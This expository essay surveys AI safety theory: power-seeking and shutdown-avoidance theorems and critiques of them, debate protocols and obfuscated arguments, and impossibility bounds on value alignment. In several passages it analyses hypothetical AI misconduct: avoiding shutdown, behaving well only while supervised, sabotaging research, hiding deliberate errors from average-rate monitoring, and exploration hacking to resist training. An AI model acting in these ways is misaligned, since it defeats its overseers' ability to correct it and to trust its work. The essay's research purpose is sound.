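It is harder to infer the likely results of training from a theorem about most reward functions, because the theorem counts every permutation equally and developers do not choose reward functions at random. Suppose 99.9% of permutations favour continuing, but developers who want a system that accepts shutdown succeed 90% of the time. The probability that the system avoids shutdown is then at most 10%, regardless of the share of permutations that favour continuing. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking.

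An agent can keep its own options open without taking options away from anyone else. For example, an agent that prefers a library to being shut down has not disempowered anybody. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but say they do not yet formally understand when this happens. They also caution that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

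*The Veto Variable* (2026) makes a bolder claim, that power-seeking "is not a hypothesis about future superintelligences". It argues this because researchers have proved or measured power-seeking in the settings where they currently can, such as optimal policies under symmetric rewards and small grid worlds. It correctly notes that the theorems describe tendencies across possible goals, not facts about any particular agent. But power-seeking in the theorems means preferring states with more options, and proving this in those settings doesn't show whether a future system will try to take power from people.

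### What an argument for catastrophe needs

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) uses the name Catastrophic Goal Pursuit for the claim that many intelligent agents would pursue power so strongly that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity. He holds that this claim would have to be true for power-seeking to threaten humanity's existence. It is much stronger than the claim that power is useful. Thorstad notes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it.

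He examines Turner and colleagues' model and an earlier one that Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares published in 2015. The earlier model divides the universe into regions, and the agent maximises the sum of its utilities for all of them. If the agent is indifferent to a region, it drains that region's resources whenever this lets it gain more elsewhere. If it cares about the region, it still drains the resources when the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose in that region. Suppose a unit of resources is worth 1 to the agent in the region where people live and 3 in another region. The agent gains 2 for each unit it moves from the human region to the other.

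Thorstad raises five challenges:

| Challenge | Turner and colleagues | Benson-Tilsen and Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Premise shifting: the theorem establishes a different claim from the one the argument needs | It concerns keeping options open and avoiding shutdown | It concerns trade-offs between regions |
| The wise fool: the agent can defeat humanity but has a very simple mind | Its goal is a list of rewards for states | Its goal is a sum of regional utilities |
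| Designer neutrality: the model assumes almost nothing about the designers | It counts all permutations of the rewards | It gives no reason to expect the human region to have a low weight |
| Threat durability: a simple fix might remove the danger | Designers could replace shutdown with a harmless state that has many options | Designers could limit the agent's utilities or make it averse to risk |
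| Amorality: the agent lacks moral understanding or motivation | Most permutations of good values favour bad actions | The agent ignores moral reasons against taking people's resources |

The wise-fool challenge seems weakest against Turner and colleagues' theorems. An optimal policy may require very sophisticated reasoning, so their model simplifies the agent's goals much more than its intelligence.

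On designer neutrality, Thorstad suggests that designers could give the human region a large weight, so that resources would flow towards people. But the agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's example values a region only by how many of its bits are set to 1, so a large weight would lead it to fill the human region with 1s, which people don't want either. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that human preferences are too complicated for a powerful agent to satisfy by accident. This may be true, but as Thorstad points out, their theorems don't establish it.

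His example for threat durability, the Dreamland problem, is a more serious difficulty for the counting argument. It replaces the shutdown state with a network of states in which the agent only counts sheep, and which it can never leave. If the final states reachable from the fork were three in Dreamland, the library and the workshop, the best one would be in Dreamland in three-fifths of all permutations. With a large enough Dreamland, the theorem implies that going there is optimal for most reward functions. If that prediction is right, designers have an easy way to make agents harmless. If it is wrong because a sensible agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally, counting states is a poor way to predict the agent's behaviour.

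One could reply that we should count only differences likely to matter to an agent's goal, and that the world outside contains many more of these than Dreamland does. This is reasonable, but it requires an assumption about which goals are likely. Turner agreed in an online discussion that random utility functions over whole histories might not lead to instrumental convergence. He expected it from reward functions because they are simpler and usually offer repeated ways to earn more reward. Shah's twitching robot illustrates the difference, since a utility function over histories can reward any behaviour.

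Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, drops the earlier model and adds an objection to the permutations themselves. Suppose he can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Three-quarters of the permutations of his values favour a crime, but this is almost no evidence of how likely he is to commit one. Adding more possible crimes would raise the fraction without making him more dangerous. He argues that the count matters only if the agent could easily have ended up with the permuted values, and the model includes no training process that could show this.

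This objection shows that the count shouldn't be treated as a probability. It doesn't show that training will produce good values, and Thorstad's evidence for that is weaker. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up research. It said it would not, and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model can recognise the moral problem, but not how it would act with real power. As Thorstad notes, a system that wanted to disempower humanity would be unlikely to announce its plans.

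### What survives random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used standard expected utility theory to examine instrumental convergence. He found that, even if an agent's desires are random, rationality biases it towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires, or give it more choices later. These biases include part of what Bostrom predicted, but not a general drive to acquire resources or take control.

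A small example shows how a modest bias against chance can arise. An agent can choose outcome W, outcome X, or a coin toss between outcomes Y and Z, and the utilities of the four outcomes are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. All three choices are worth 0.5 on average, but the coin toss is worth the average of two utilities, which is less often extremely high than a single utility. The coin toss is therefore the best choice about 29% of the time, while W and X are each the best about 35% of the time.

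Biases can also conflict, since a plan that gives an agent more choices later may leave more to chance now. When asked, Gallow said he had no idea which bias would outweigh the other in a particular decision. According to Thorstad, Gallow also argues that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options, for instance by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

Critics have objected to how Gallow counts. Suppose there are 100 possible plans, each equally likely to be the best, and 90 of them begin with improving technology. The best plan then has a 90% chance of beginning this way. Gallow defended his way of spreading probability over desires as the most natural he could find and asked critics which distribution they would use instead. The request is fair, but the 90% in the example comes from the list of plans, not the distribution over desires. The counting argument about shutdown depends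 on the list of states in the same way.

The bias towards preserving desires that Gallow describes should not be taken as a requirement of rationality. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a colleague, argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

A newer formal result supports part of Bostrom's claim. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) concludes that the idea of power as a convergent goal is partly right, but proves that no such goal can rank all of an agent's options. For example, one option might give an agent a laboratory and another a large audience. Neither makes possible everything the other does, so the agent's choice depends on what it wants. The paper argues that convergence predicts more when an agent could gain absolute or nearly absolute power. This makes sense, because an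 agent that could bring about any outcome could achieve its goal at least as well as it could with less power. The theory is therefore most informative about situations that no deployed system has been in.

### Goals that fit the training data

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to extend the result to trained systems. They replace the set of all reward functions with the training-compatible goal set, which contains every reward function for which the agent's training behaviour was optimal. In the game CoinRun, for example, researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level. A reward for reaching the coin and a reward for reaching the end were both compatible with this training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

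The proof concerns an agent in a new situation, where it can either shut down or continue to states that never occurred in training. The shutdown state never occurred in training either, so swapping its reward with that of another new state does not affect how well the goal fits the training data. Suppose the agent can reach and keep revisiting n new states, and cares enough about the future that repeated visits to one of them count for more than one immediate visit. Whenever a goal favours shutdown, n different swaps turn it into a goal that favours continuing. So at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. With nine such states, that is at least 90%. As the discount factor β approaches 1, n rises to the total number of reachable states that the agent can keep revisiting.

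Krakovna and Kramar list six simplifying assumptions:

- the agent learns a goal during training;
- training picks that goal at random from the training-compatible set;
- there are finitely many states and actions;
- no reward is negative;
- the agent cares enough about the future;
- the agent cannot get from the new situation back to any state it visited in training.

The argument depends mainly on the assumption that training picks a goal at random, and the paper's own CoinRun example counts against this. If the rewards of new states were drawn at random, an agent would have no reason to head anywhere in particular when the coin was moved. The CoinRun agent instead ran competently to the end of the level, following a regular but wrong pattern it had learned in training. Such patterns might lead a system to avoid shutdown or to accept it, and we can't tell which by counting the goals that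 fit the data.

The proof also fails if shutdowns occur in training, because swapping the shutdown state's reward could then produce a goal that no longer fits the data. This gives developers a reason to include shutdowns in training, though it doesn't guarantee that a system trained this way will accept them later.

### Ngo and Turner on optimal policies

The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected to Turner's whole approach. In an online exchange, Turner argued that researchers often train agents with algorithms that provably converge to an optimal policy, and that optimal behaviour is easier to analyse than nearly optimal behaviour. He acknowledged in a footnote that these proofs cover tabular algorithms, which store a separate entry for every state, and that nobody uses such algorithms for real tasks. He added that anyone who considers a system safe in practice but unsafe at the optimum should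 have a strong explanation of why. He compared his method to studying a spherical cow before adding the details of a real one.

Ngo replied that almost none of the non-trivial theoretical results hold for function approximators, such as neural networks, which practical systems use to estimate values for states they have never seen. Almost no non-trivial agent is therefore proven to converge to an optimal policy. He said that in anything like the real world, the optimal policy is impossibly complex and requires infinite computing power. He adapted Turner's comparison to a spherical cow by giving the cow infinite weight, so that it swallows the hill it was supposed to roll down. He also disagreed that one must understand the optimum first. He knew almost nothing about optimal play in the strategy game StarCraft, but could still say that AlphaStar, an AI system that plays it, would not take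 over the world. He added that studying the wrong idealisation could even make people worse at understanding real systems.

Turner answered that we can know what a capable agent won't do without knowing what it will do. He couldn't predict Garry Kasparov's opening move, but was confident that Kasparov wouldn't let him force checkmate in two moves. In the same way, if people can see that avoiding shutdown better serves a goal, a superintelligent agent with that goal can see it too.

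This is Turner's best argument, because it requires only that an agent can recognise a clearly better plan. But it assumes that the agent has such a goal and acts on it. Ngo then pressed this point, saying that the goals agents learn may be very different from a random sample of reward functions, and that neural networks might be good at learning to follow rules and bad at learning to plan for outcomes.

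Turner later added a note to the exchange accepting Ngo's view that thinking about optimal policies at all is misguided. He wrote that he had been "very wrong to disagree" and that this serious error had made his work much less influential. He still thinks the theorems are interesting, but as claims about utility functions that an agent represents internally and uses for planning, not about optimal policies for a reward function. On this reading, the theorems apply to a trained system only if it has such a utility function, and one has to examine the system to find out whether it does.

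Ngo objects to the method but takes the danger seriously. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), written with colleagues, argues that highly capable systems will probably develop broad goals that conflict with people's interests. Such systems would behave well as long as they expected supervisors to penalise misbehaviour, and seek power more openly once they noticed that training was over. This argument starts from learned goals, so it needs evidence about what training produces, but it doesn't assume that any system is optimal.

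### What an experiment could test

No experiment can refute the theorems, because they are mathematical statements about permutations. Researchers could train 100 agents on each of the six reward functions at the fork, and if about 400 of the 600 agents continued, training would have found the optimal policies. But the researchers would have chosen the rewards, so they would learn nothing about the goals that ordinary training produces. *The Veto Variable* counts measurements in grid worlds as evidence, but for the same reason, they don't show what goals ordinary training produces.

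Giving a language model a chance to prevent its own shutdown would measure how often a model with one particular training history does so under particular instructions, which is a different question from the one the theorems address. A high rate would matter to the model's operators whatever the cause. But the model might prevent shutdown because its instructions emphasise finishing the task, or because it imitates stories about machines that resist being switched off. Researchers would have to vary the instructions to distinguish these explanations from a general preference for keeping options open. A rate of zero would not contradict the theorems, since they allow any number of individual agents to accept shutdown.

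Thorstad describes an experiment that shows why the cause of resource accumulation matters. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. In a new environment with many keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. The agent had apparently come to treat collecting keys as a goal in itself, since keys are useful for opening chests only if the agent goes on to open them. Instrumental convergence explains accumulation by the usefulness of resources, so it doesn't explain this case, even though the behaviour resembles the accumulation that Turner and colleagues conjectured.

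To test Krakovna and Kramar's inference directly, researchers would need many agents that behave equally well in training but learned in different ways, for instance from different random starting parameters. They would then offer each agent shutdown in a new situation with, say, nine other states that it could keep revisiting. If training picked goals at random from those that fit the data, at least about 90% of the agents should avoid shutdown. A much lower share would be evidence that training favours some of those goals over others. A share close to 90% would be harder to interpret, because a habit shared by all the agents could also produce it.

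## Debate and asymptotic guarantees of honesty

Power-seeking theorems count reward functions, but developers choose which one to train on. Debate is a proposal for choosing one under which telling the truth earns the most reward, even on questions that human supervisors can't answer. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes it as a game between two AI systems. Both answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and both systems learn by playing it many times.

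The debate proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question about people and AI systems, whereas their theorem concerns debaters with unlimited computing power.

### How a short debate can settle a long question

Suppose Alice and Bob are debating how many primes are below 16. The answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice says seven. The rules make her split the range in half and give a count for each half, so she claims four primes from 0 to 7 and three from 8 to 15. The first count is right and the second is one too high, so Bob points to the second. Alice splits that range and claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob points to 12 to 15. Two splits later, Alice is claiming that 15 is prime, and the judge sees that it is 3 × 5.

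The judge has checked four sums and one number. For the primes below 2¹⁰⁰, the judge would check 100 sums and one number. If Alice had told the truth throughout, Bob would have had no false count to point to.

Complexity theory describes the limits of this method. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve when its memory use is limited in the same way but its running time is not. Counting primes is in PSPACE because a computer can check the numbers one by one and store only a running total.

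In the table, H is a judge that runs in polynomial time, and H = 1 means the judge sides with Alice. The symbol ∃x means "there is a statement x", and ∀y means "for every reply y".

| Length of the debate | Alice can win if | Problems it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| No statements | H(q) = 1 | P: the judge can find the answer alone |
| One statement by Alice | ∃x H(q, x) = 1 | NP: the judge can check a proof |
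| A statement and a reply | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1 | Σ₂P, the next level up |
| A number of statements that grows polynomially | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1 | PSPACE |

Irving and colleagues prove that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play gives the right answer. The theorem follows from the standard result that every PSPACE problem can be written in the form in the last row. Each debate follows only one path through an enormous tree of possible arguments, but if both players always choose their best move, the winner on that path is the player who would win if the whole tree were examined. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy and do not expect practical machine learning to solve all of PSPACE.

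### A flaw that nobody can find

Assuming optimal play leaves out the work Bob has to do. In a debate about how many primes there are below 2²⁰⁰, the judge needs only 200 sums and one primality test, but Bob has to know which half of the range Alice miscounted. Counting the primes by the fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite would take on the order of 10³⁰ steps.

Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that limited computing power holds back honest debaters more than dishonest ones, which makes the limit a more serious problem. In tests with human players and judges, they found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this an obfuscated argument and had no fix for it.

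Prime numbers provide another example. Let x be the product of two secret primes of about 1,024 bits each. Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the possible factors up to √x into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob can run a fast test which proves that x is not prime, so he knows that one of the ten claims is false. But the test doesn't reveal the factor, and the difficulty of finding such factors protects much of the world's encrypted data. If Bob guesses an interval in each round, he has about one chance in 10³⁰⁸ of reaching the factor.

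A judge could run the fast test too, so nobody would be fooled about this x, but arguments about medicine or software can have the same structure without any such test. With unlimited computing power, Bob factors x and honesty wins, as the 2018 theorem requires, but with any realistic amount the liar wins. Faster computers don't help much, since Alice can choose a longer number.

### Writing out the whole argument

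*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a protocol in which one debater writes out every step of an argument, the other names one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The honest debater then needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument. The protocol uses cross-examination, in which separate copies of a debater answer questions and can't coordinate their answers.

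People often disagree about a step, so a second theorem treats each human judgement as random. In one example, Alice reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and she excludes a study after estimating that 75% of people would call its method flawed. If Bob objects, the judge asks people and checks whether the share who call the method flawed is close enough to 75%.

Small errors in such estimates could add up over a long argument, so the theorem assumes that the argument is K-Lipschitz, meaning that if no judgement's probability changes by more than δ, the probability of the final answer changes by less than Kδ. The protocol then accepts a correct claim at least 60% of the time and a false one at most 40% of the time. A majority of 101 independent runs would be right about 98% of the time.

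The number of judgements is of the order of K², so if K is constant, the theorem guarantees that the number doesn't grow as arguments get longer. But the number can still be large. For K = 1, the published protocol has to detect errors of 1/600 in Alice's estimate, and its formula calls for about 20 million judgements of the disputed step. A later proof could reduce that figure, and a version that the researchers checked by computer uses different constants.

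The bigger limitation is that someone must be able to write out the whole argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a version of the argument that people can judge may be far too long to produce, even when the AI's own calculation is short. Debaters would then have to focus on part of it, as in the prime-counting game, which makes obfuscated arguments possible again.

### Letting Bob be unsure

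In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into subclaims, but Bob, the estimator, only has to give each one a probability instead of finding the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She gains if she is right and loses if she is wrong, in proportion to the size of the error. The debate continues with the subclaim she picked, and human judgement settles the last round.

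Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither player can tell which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she does the same in the next round, he is off by about 1 point. Alice gains very little from an error she can't locate, so she no longer benefits from hiding flaws.

Bob could also use this against an honest Alice by casting slight doubt on many true subclaims. The theorem therefore requires ρ-stability, which means that if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion drawn from those answers is wrong with probability at most ρε. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. Overturning a quarter of the favourable studies would eliminate the majority, so ρ is 4. For a proof with 100 steps that must all be correct, ρ is 100.

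The main theorem has two parts:

- If Alice can answer every subclaim and her argument is stable, telling the truth earns her an expected payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels in the debate. This holds against any Bob, however powerful.
- For every strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob of limited size who keeps her average payoff down to about 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly.

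The second part doesn't require stability. If a true argument is unstable, Alice can't earn her reward with it, so the protocol becomes less useful but no more dangerous. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check mathematical proofs and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

They also prove that Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly in every approximate Stackelberg equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, Alice commits to a strategy, Bob responds almost optimally, and Alice could gain almost nothing by committing to a different strategy.

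The conditions for this are strict. Suppose each claim has 6 subclaims, the debate has 5 levels, ρ is 4, and developers will accept 1% wrong answers. Then ε is 0.002, and ε/ρ^(d+1) is about one in two million. Alice may be unable to answer the subclaims on at most that fraction of questions, and stability may fail on at most that fraction too. Training also has to bring both players' payoffs within that distance of the best they could get. The bound on Bob's size, apart from an unstated constant, is about 10²⁰ times the length of the question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe Bob's effort as comparable to Alice's, which is true only in the complexity theory sense, where constant factors don't count. Training might work well under weaker conditions, but this theorem doesn't show that it would.

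The proof also doesn't provide a way to train Bob. It constructs him by repeatedly correcting his probabilities wherever Alice's strategy could distinguish them from the truth, and each correction requires knowing the truth. The researchers say nobody can run this procedure. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but training him would require a different method.

| Protocol | Computing power of the honest player | What the argument must be like |
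|---|---|---|
| Original debate (2018) | Unlimited | Any problem in PSPACE |
| Doubly-efficient debate (2023) | Polynomial, against an unlimited opponent | Short enough to write out in full, and K-Lipschitz if judgements are random |
| Prover–estimator debate (2025) | A polynomial factor more for Bob than for Alice | Stable, with subclaims that Alice can answer |

An earlier version of the prover–estimator paper had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability with conditional probabilities. The July 2026 version fixes this by using the separate probability of each subclaim. A safety argument that relies on a new proof should account for the possibility of such errors.

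### Four claims and where they need a limit

Theorems like these could supply the asymptotic guarantees that the Alignment Team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) hopes to combine with evidence that training converges. For debate, the team acknowledges that it still needs a reason to believe that a training run has reached an equilibrium of the game when it stops improving. Learning theory can guarantee convergence to a nearly optimal solution for convex problems, where every local minimum is also a global minimum, but training a neural network is not a convex problem.

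Buhl and colleagues work out what a complete argument would need. Their example is an AI agent that does research for its developer in an offline data centre. It might work for 12 hours, replacing one to two weeks of human labour, and send back a paper. The developer then resets the data centre. The danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for instance by faking results. The argument that it won't consists of four claims.

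*Training has taught the system to play the game well.* This means that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, where neither debater could do much better with any other policy. Here the argument treats a finite training run as though it had reached its limit. Buhl and colleagues cite fast algorithms for games small enough to list every strategy in a table, but call this weak evidence because debate is not such a game.

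*Good play means correct answers.* The standard of correctness is an imaginary computation that works through every possible argument and counterargument and consults a simulated human judge at the end of each one. Running it would take too much computing power. The claim is that debate gives nearly the same answers, which depends on stability, and that these answers are mostly true. The answers might not be mostly true even with unlimited computing power. An experienced researcher may be right about which project is promising without being able to defend the choice step by step. A debater could also use a word in different senses in two subclaims, and judges who see only one subclaim at a time would miss the switch.

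*The system won't get much worse after deployment.* The developer keeps training it on debates about its latest work. Let L be the most that a single bad decision can cost, k the number of decisions between updates, and ε′ the error rate in equilibrium. Buhl and colleagues suggest that the total loss over T decisions could be of the order of

L·k·√T + L·ε′·T.

This is L·k/√T + L·ε′ per decision. The first term goes to zero as T grows, so only the error-rate term L·ε′ remains in the limit. But with k = 100 and ε′ = 0.001, and ignoring constants, the first term is still a hundred times the second after a million decisions, and the two become equal only after ten billion.

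*The remaining errors can't do unacceptable harm.* This claim is about deployment, not training. For it to hold, sabotage must require more bad actions than the agent could take before the next reset. The limit theorems bear on this claim through the error rate, because they allow some errors however long training lasts.

Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques. This is fair, and the weakest part of the argument is the claim about training.

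### When training never sees the better move

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a system tries. Suppose Bob knows a decisive counterargument but has only a one-in-a-billion chance of using it in any given debate. After ten million debates, there is a 99% chance that he has never used it and so has never been rewarded for it. His results level off, and training appears to have converged. But he could still do better by using the counterargument, so the game is not in equilibrium and the theorem about equilibria doesn't apply.

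This can happen by accident. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) study the case where it is strategic. They define exploration hacking as an agent altering its exploration during reinforcement learning to influence the outcome of training. Their main finding is that language models trained to under-explore can resist later reinforcement learning, although simple forms of the behaviour are detectable. Because the researchers created this behaviour on purpose, the result shows that it is possible, not that ordinary training produces it. They mention debate as one of the methods whose safety cases exploration hacking could undermine.

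Debate is supposed to protect against such behaviour because each player is rewarded for exposing the other. This protection is weaker if both players are copies of one model with the same reason to keep an argument from the judge. Buhl and colleagues propose freezing Alice and training Bob further against her. If her reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that she had already found her best strategy, but it would also hardly fall if the new Bob held back too. Buhl and colleagues list several other ideas, such as using a trusted model to estimate how much more reward exploration could find, but say they don't yet know how to obtain robust guarantees.

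Debaters may be unable to learn the game even if they try as hard as they can. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier theory for mostly assuming that the debaters know how the judge decides. In their model, the debaters know only a set of possible judges, receive one verdict per question and never see the correct answer. For some problems, opposing debaters can't learn at all, while cooperating ones learn after a fixed number of mistakes. Cooperating means that Bob raises objections in good faith to help find the truth. A safety case can't assume good faith, because that is close to what it has to establish.

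### A thousand errors in a million answers

UK AISI expects asymptotic guarantees based on learning theory to ensure a success rate of 1 − ε. With ε = 0.001, a million answers contain about 1,000 errors. Learning theory usually treats these errors as random, but a sufficiently advanced system might choose which answers to get wrong.

Suppose the agent takes a million actions in 1,000 sessions of 1,000 actions, and that sabotage requires 20 bad actions in one session. If the agent's errors are random and average one per session, the chance that any given session contains 20 or more is less than one in a billion billion, and even then the errors would probably not form a plan. A strategic agent with the same error rate could behave perfectly in 950 sessions and put 20 errors into each of the other 50. Measuring the average error rate, however accurately, can't distinguish the two agents because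 it is the same for both.

Buhl and colleagues partly address this by assuming that every error has the worst possible effect. Their argument still needs a limit on the number of errors in each session, because a limit on the average over all sessions would allow the 50 sabotaged sessions. Resetting the data centre makes it harder to spread a plan over several sessions. Continued training should also discourage errors that judges can detect, so the agent would have to rely on those that judges miss.

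Random errors may be acceptable when no single answer matters much, for example when researchers use the agent to suggest experiments and then check the results. They would be unacceptable if one wrong answer could shut down a hospital. Strategic errors can make even the research use dangerous if one paper can contain enough of them.

Repeating the debate helps only against some errors. Buhl and colleagues would accept a paper only if it passes several debates. If each debate has an independent 10% chance of failing to expose a false claim, three debates will all fail 0.1% of the time. But if the claim appeals to a bias that all the judges share, they may all accept it, and a strategic agent would look for such claims.

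Occasional misjudgements can also impair learning. Lechner and colleagues construct problems where the best deterministic learner makes at most d mistakes if every verdict is right, but at least on the order of d·k mistakes if k verdicts are wrong. With d = 10, 100 wrong verdicts could cause about 1,000 mistakes, up to a constant factor. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answers apart from k corrupted ones, the number of mistakes can stay close to k when k is large. The result covers specially constructed problems and doesn't show that typical debates are this fragile, but it rules out a general guarantee that the system's error rate will approach the judges' error rate.

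### What experiments have measured

Irving and colleagues ran the first debate experiment on images of handwritten digits. Two agents that could see the whole image competed to convince a judge, a classifier that could see only a few pixels. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. According to Buhl and colleagues, later experiments with text also found gains mainly when the debaters had information that the judge lacked, and by 2025 the gains had not carried over to debates where the judge had nearly as much information as the debaters.

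Many experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge questions it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises three studies with human and AI judges. They found that judges are less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time. This supports having an opponent, but a consultant that lies half the time is a weak baseline.

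In newer results, the effect of debate depends on the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compares judges' accuracy before and after a debate, so that what they already knew isn't counted as a benefit of debate. In one setting, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.85% to 90.40% (p = 0.044) but lowered that of Claude Sonnet 4 from 85.26% to 78.95% (p = 0.068). Both results are statistically weak, and the decline could be due to chance. Still, developers who replace human judges with cheaper AI ones can't assume that the AI judges will benefit from debate as people do.

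*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines whether debate gives a weak judge a better training signal about a stronger model's answers, a question closer to the safety case. It also describes 2025 research comparing oversight in four games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given skill gap between the overseer and the system it oversees, but success fell in all four games as that system grew stronger. The 2018 theorem has no such decline, because its judge stays reliable however strong the debaters become.

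These accuracy figures don't test the assumptions of prover–estimator debate. Human players produced obfuscated arguments in 2020, but whether AI debaters do so, and whether instability matters in practice, were still on UK AISI's list of open problems in 2025. UK AISI proposed testing stability directly by making small changes to the answers in a debate and measuring how often the conclusion changes. If making each subclaim wrong 1% of the time changed the conclusion 4% of the time, that would fit a ρ of 4. If it changed the conclusion half the time, ρ would be at least 50. With five levels, the payoff that the theorem guarantees for honesty would then fall from about one in 4,000 to less than one in 15 billion.

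## Impossibility results about ideal agents

The debate theorems become weaker when the debaters have less computing power than the proofs assume. A theorem about what agents cannot do may be less affected. If perfectly rational agents with unlimited computing power can't do something efficiently, it seems to follow that weaker agents can't either.

### From ideal agents to weaker ones

Suppose one player picks a whole number from 1 to 1,000,000, and another has to find it by asking yes-or-no questions. Halving the range each time takes at most 20 questions. Nobody can guarantee success with 19, because 19 answers can distinguish only 2¹⁹ = 524,288 numbers. This limit applies even to a questioner with unlimited computing power, so it also applies to any questioner with less.

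In general, let c(s) be the worst-case cost of a strategy s. If an ideal agent can use every strategy that a real agent can use, then

lowest c(s) for the ideal agent ≤ lowest c(s) for the real agent.

A proof that the left side is at least 20 therefore also covers the real agent, but a proof that it is at most 20 does not, because the real agent may be unable to carry out the ideal agent's best strategy. For the same reason, a possibility result about ideal agents may not hold for real ones. In debate, for instance, an honest player with unlimited computing power can always find the flaw in a false argument, but a real player may miss it.

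The inequality holds only if the task, the standard of success and the available strategies match. If the first player always picks a birth year from the past 128 years, the task is easier and 7 questions are enough. If an answer within 1,000 of the number counts as success, 9 are enough. If the child can look over the first player's shoulder, which the ideal questioner could not do, it needs no questions.

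### Nayebi's agreement problem

Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, applied this reasoning to getting AI systems to share people's values in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026). Nayebi considers N agents, some human and some AI, and M objectives. Each objective is a function f that scores every possible state of affairs between 0 and 1. One objective might be harmlessness, and a state might be a conversation plus all the relevant facts about the user.

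Each agent has a prior over the D possible states and some private information. The agents send each other messages and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. They have reached agreement when, for every objective and every pair of agents i and k,

P(|Eᵢ[f] − Eₖ[f]| ≤ ε) > 1 − δ,

where Eᵢ[f] is the score that agent i expects given what it knows. With ε = 0.1, an AI system that expects a harmlessness score of 0.80 agrees with a rater who expects 0.75, but not with one who expects 0.60. The agents may start from different priors, and ν measures the distance between them.

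The table gives Nayebi's main bounds, leaving out constant factors. The lower bounds are for the hardest cases.

| Agents and ways of communicating | Cost of agreement |
|---|---|
| Unlimited computing power, any method | At least M·N²·log(1/ε) bits |
| Unlimited computing power, but each bit can change the odds only by a limited factor, and the agents first build a common prior in a particular way | At least M·N²·(D·ν + log(1/ε)) bits |
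| Unlimited computing power, Nayebi's own method | At most M·N²·D + M³·N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages |
| Limited computing power, learning about each other's beliefs by sampling | At least 1/ν samples before the first message |
| Limited computing power, Nayebi's own sampling method | At most a time that grows exponentially with D |

In the first row, doubling the number of objectives doubles the bound, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. Greater precision raises the bound slowly, since reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 only doubles it. Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable. In a June 2026 talk on the same work, Nayebi said the principle behind this is that people should avoid in practice whatever is already inefficient for ideal cooperative agents.

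### Does the bound transfer?

The first bound covers every method of communication, so it is the best candidate for transfer to real agents. But it is smaller than "intractable" suggests: with 1,000 objectives, 100 agents and ε = 0.01, it comes to about 66 million bits, or 8 megabytes. The bound becomes astronomical only if the number of objectives does, for example if every state needs its own objective. A hundred yes-or-no facts produce about 10³⁰ states. Whether human values require that many objectives is a question about people, which is outside the theorem's scope.

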